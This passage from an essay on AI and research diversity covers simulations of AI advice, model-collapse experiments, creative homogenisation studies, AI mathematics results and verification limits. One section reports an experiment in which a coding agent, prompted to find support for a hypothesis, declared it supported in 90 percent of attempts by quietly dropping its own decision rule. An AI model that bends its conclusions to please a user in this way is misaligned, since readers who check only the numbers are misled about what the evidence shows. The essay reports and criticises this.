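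The researchers also matched the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The English articles were significantly better represented for five of the eight countries they could compare, and the local-language articles were not significantly better represented for any. The team wrote its prompts in English, and the gap might be smaller if the prompts were in Portuguese, for example. Still, answers can become more varied and continue to reflect one language's version of events.

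### When shared advice reduces variety

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to compare science with and without AI, because no one can make that comparison directly. In the main version of the simulation, 100 research teams each make 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to study a problem, and the value of each decision depends on nine of the others. AI can advise on only ten of the 20 decisions, such as how to analyse data. The other ten might include how to win the trust of patients in a trial.

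In each round, a team does one of three things:

1. It looks at the teams it knows and copies the most successful one.
2. It changes one decision within its own expertise.
3. It asks the AI for advice on the ten decisions that the AI covers.

The team keeps the change only if its results improve. The basic AI advises everyone to copy the ten decisions of whichever team is currently doing best.

The AI's uniform advice reduced variety in every setting, by 25 percent on average. Whether that did harm depended on how separable the two groups of decisions were. Where at least 80 percent of the links between decisions stayed within a group, low or moderate use of the AI improved the teams' final results. At 70 percent or less, using the AI helped little at best, and heavy use made the results worse. An analysis that suited the leading team's patients didn't suit the other teams' patients, and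 teams wasted rounds finding that out.

The effect of uniform advice also depended on the teams' expertise. The advice left a small lasting benefit when each team could work on only five decisions by itself. When teams could work on 15, early gains often turned into losses because everyone settled too soon on a decent strategy instead of looking for a better one. The same advice might therefore help a country with few specialists but hold back one with many.

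Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. Advice drawn at random from the top tenth of teams helped only when the problem was easy to divide. Personalised advice, which identified the single best change for each team given its other decisions, improved results across most conditions. At low rates of use, it also kept variety about as high as without AI, or slightly higher.

The personalised AI is idealised because it has complete information about each team's circumstances and the effect of every change, although a version that sometimes erred did only slightly worse. The simulated teams can also measure exactly how well they are doing, whereas people studying poverty usually can't and may adopt bad advice that the simulated teams would have rejected. Nearly all the simulated communities ended up agreeing on a single strategy even without AI. The simulation therefore shows how AI changes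 the speed of agreement, but it can't show whether AI would lead researchers to agree in a discipline like development studies, where they never have.

Uniformity among the models themselves may also matter. Jevin West had argued, together with Bender and Bergstrom, that relying on a few models would make hypotheses less varied. Hodel and West (2025) tested a related idea in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* by repeatedly training small language models on text that the models had written. They gave all the text to one model or divided it among two, four or sixteen. The single model predicted real text best at first, but over ten rounds the group of four did best. Having several models still helped when a tenth of each round's text was human writing. These models were thousands of times smaller than current chatbots, so the result is a reason to want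 several developers but does not predict what will happen with chatbots.

### Small effects and varied methods

Experiments with people have found less homogenisation than the word "monoculture" suggests. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies of creative work and found that people who used AI produced slightly more similar output than people who didn't. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), a shorter version of the analysis, gives the effect size as 0.334, about a third of the usual spread between results. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports a small effect in published essays and artworks too.

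Choosing a research question differs from writing a story. The effect was stronger in tasks that restricted what people could write about, and research is usually restricted by a topic, a dataset and a literature. A small effect could also matter if it reached most scientists and lasted for years. But nobody has shown that it accumulates. Unlike participants in an experiment, scientists also have a reason to differ from one another, because journals reject papers that repeat known results.

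AI agents don't always choose the same methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent attempted the task 20 times with no memory of earlier attempts. Claude Code ran an average of 53 statistical models per attempt and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. None of the agents' models exactly matched a human one, but most of their estimates were close to the human estimates.

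Overall, Codex's methods were about as varied as the people's, and Claude Code's were more varied. In the Zurich project, by contrast, agents relied on one method in three quarters of their papers, perhaps because they chose questions that suited it. Even when the question was set for it, Codex used one standard kind of regression in 95 percent of its attempts, so the measured variety depends on which choices a researcher counts.

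The agents were much worse at drawing conclusions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90 percent of attempts, up from 10 percent. Its estimates hardly changed, but it had mostly dropped its rule for what counted as support, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant. A milder prompt, which gave the agent the views of a researcher opposed to immigration, changed its methods but not its conclusions.

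A reader who checked only the numbers would have found nothing wrong. Running many varied analyses can make the problem worse, because it gives a determined author more results to choose from. A journal could guard against this by asking authors to register their decision rule before the agent starts. The journal would then apply that rule to the estimates itself.

### New constructions in mathematics

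Results in mathematics have refuted the general claim, held by some critics, that language models can only recombine what people have already written. Earlier, in 2023, Lozić and Štular found nothing original in the answers of six chatbots. Tali Otmani argues that models are inherently conservative.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A few months earlier, mathematicians using the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brute-force search would have been highly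 unlikely to find it.

In the LessWrong forum post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI can do more than find counterexamples.

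A critic could reply that even a new construction combines existing ideas. But in that sense human mathematicians only recombine ideas too, so recombination isn't a weakness specific to machines. The results also don't show that AI makes mathematics more varied. A model can find an original solution to a problem that people chose, and the most-discussed problems are by definition those that already had the most attention.

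### Fields without proofs

Mathematicians can discard wrong answers with little effort. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Retraction Watch reports that the company posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, roughly one in eleven. That rate is excellent when a proof checker or a specialist can identify the successes. If an agent proposed 4,000 explanations of poverty and one in eleven was right, economists would have no comparable way of finding the right ones.

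AI isn't yet a good substitute for the missing check. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, review systems that use language models to evaluate research and conclude that they are still weak at judging novelty. In development research, such a system could reject an unfamiliar explanation from a village study and accept a fluent version of a familiar one. Human referees also make this mistake, but they don't all have the same training.

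Researchers can still test a theory that has no proof by checking its predictions. Suppose an agent suggests that farmers in a region refuse a new seed because moneylenders would take the extra harvest, while the usual explanation is that farmers don't know about the seed. Researchers could offer information in some villages and cheap credit in others, and compare how many farmers plant it. The test would take at least a season and cost far more than running a proof checker, so researchers could try only a few of the agent's ideas. They would also have to know enough about the region to judge which ones are worth testing.

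Evidence of this kind can't settle questions of value. An agent might make an original argument that a country should accept slower growth to protect its herders' way of life, and no experiment would show that it is correct. Its originality can still be useful, because people can consider an argument they hadn't heard before. They would have to judge it by whether its reasons persuade them, and the herders' judgement would matter as much as the economists'.

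Research could narrow because some answers are easier to check than others. If AI makes rapid progress wherever a computer can verify the answer, funders and ambitious students may move towards those questions, just as social scientists moved towards questionnaires when studies went online. Mathematics would flourish, and so might the parts of economics that resemble it. Subjects such as the history of a village could lose researchers even if nobody used a biased chatbot to study them.
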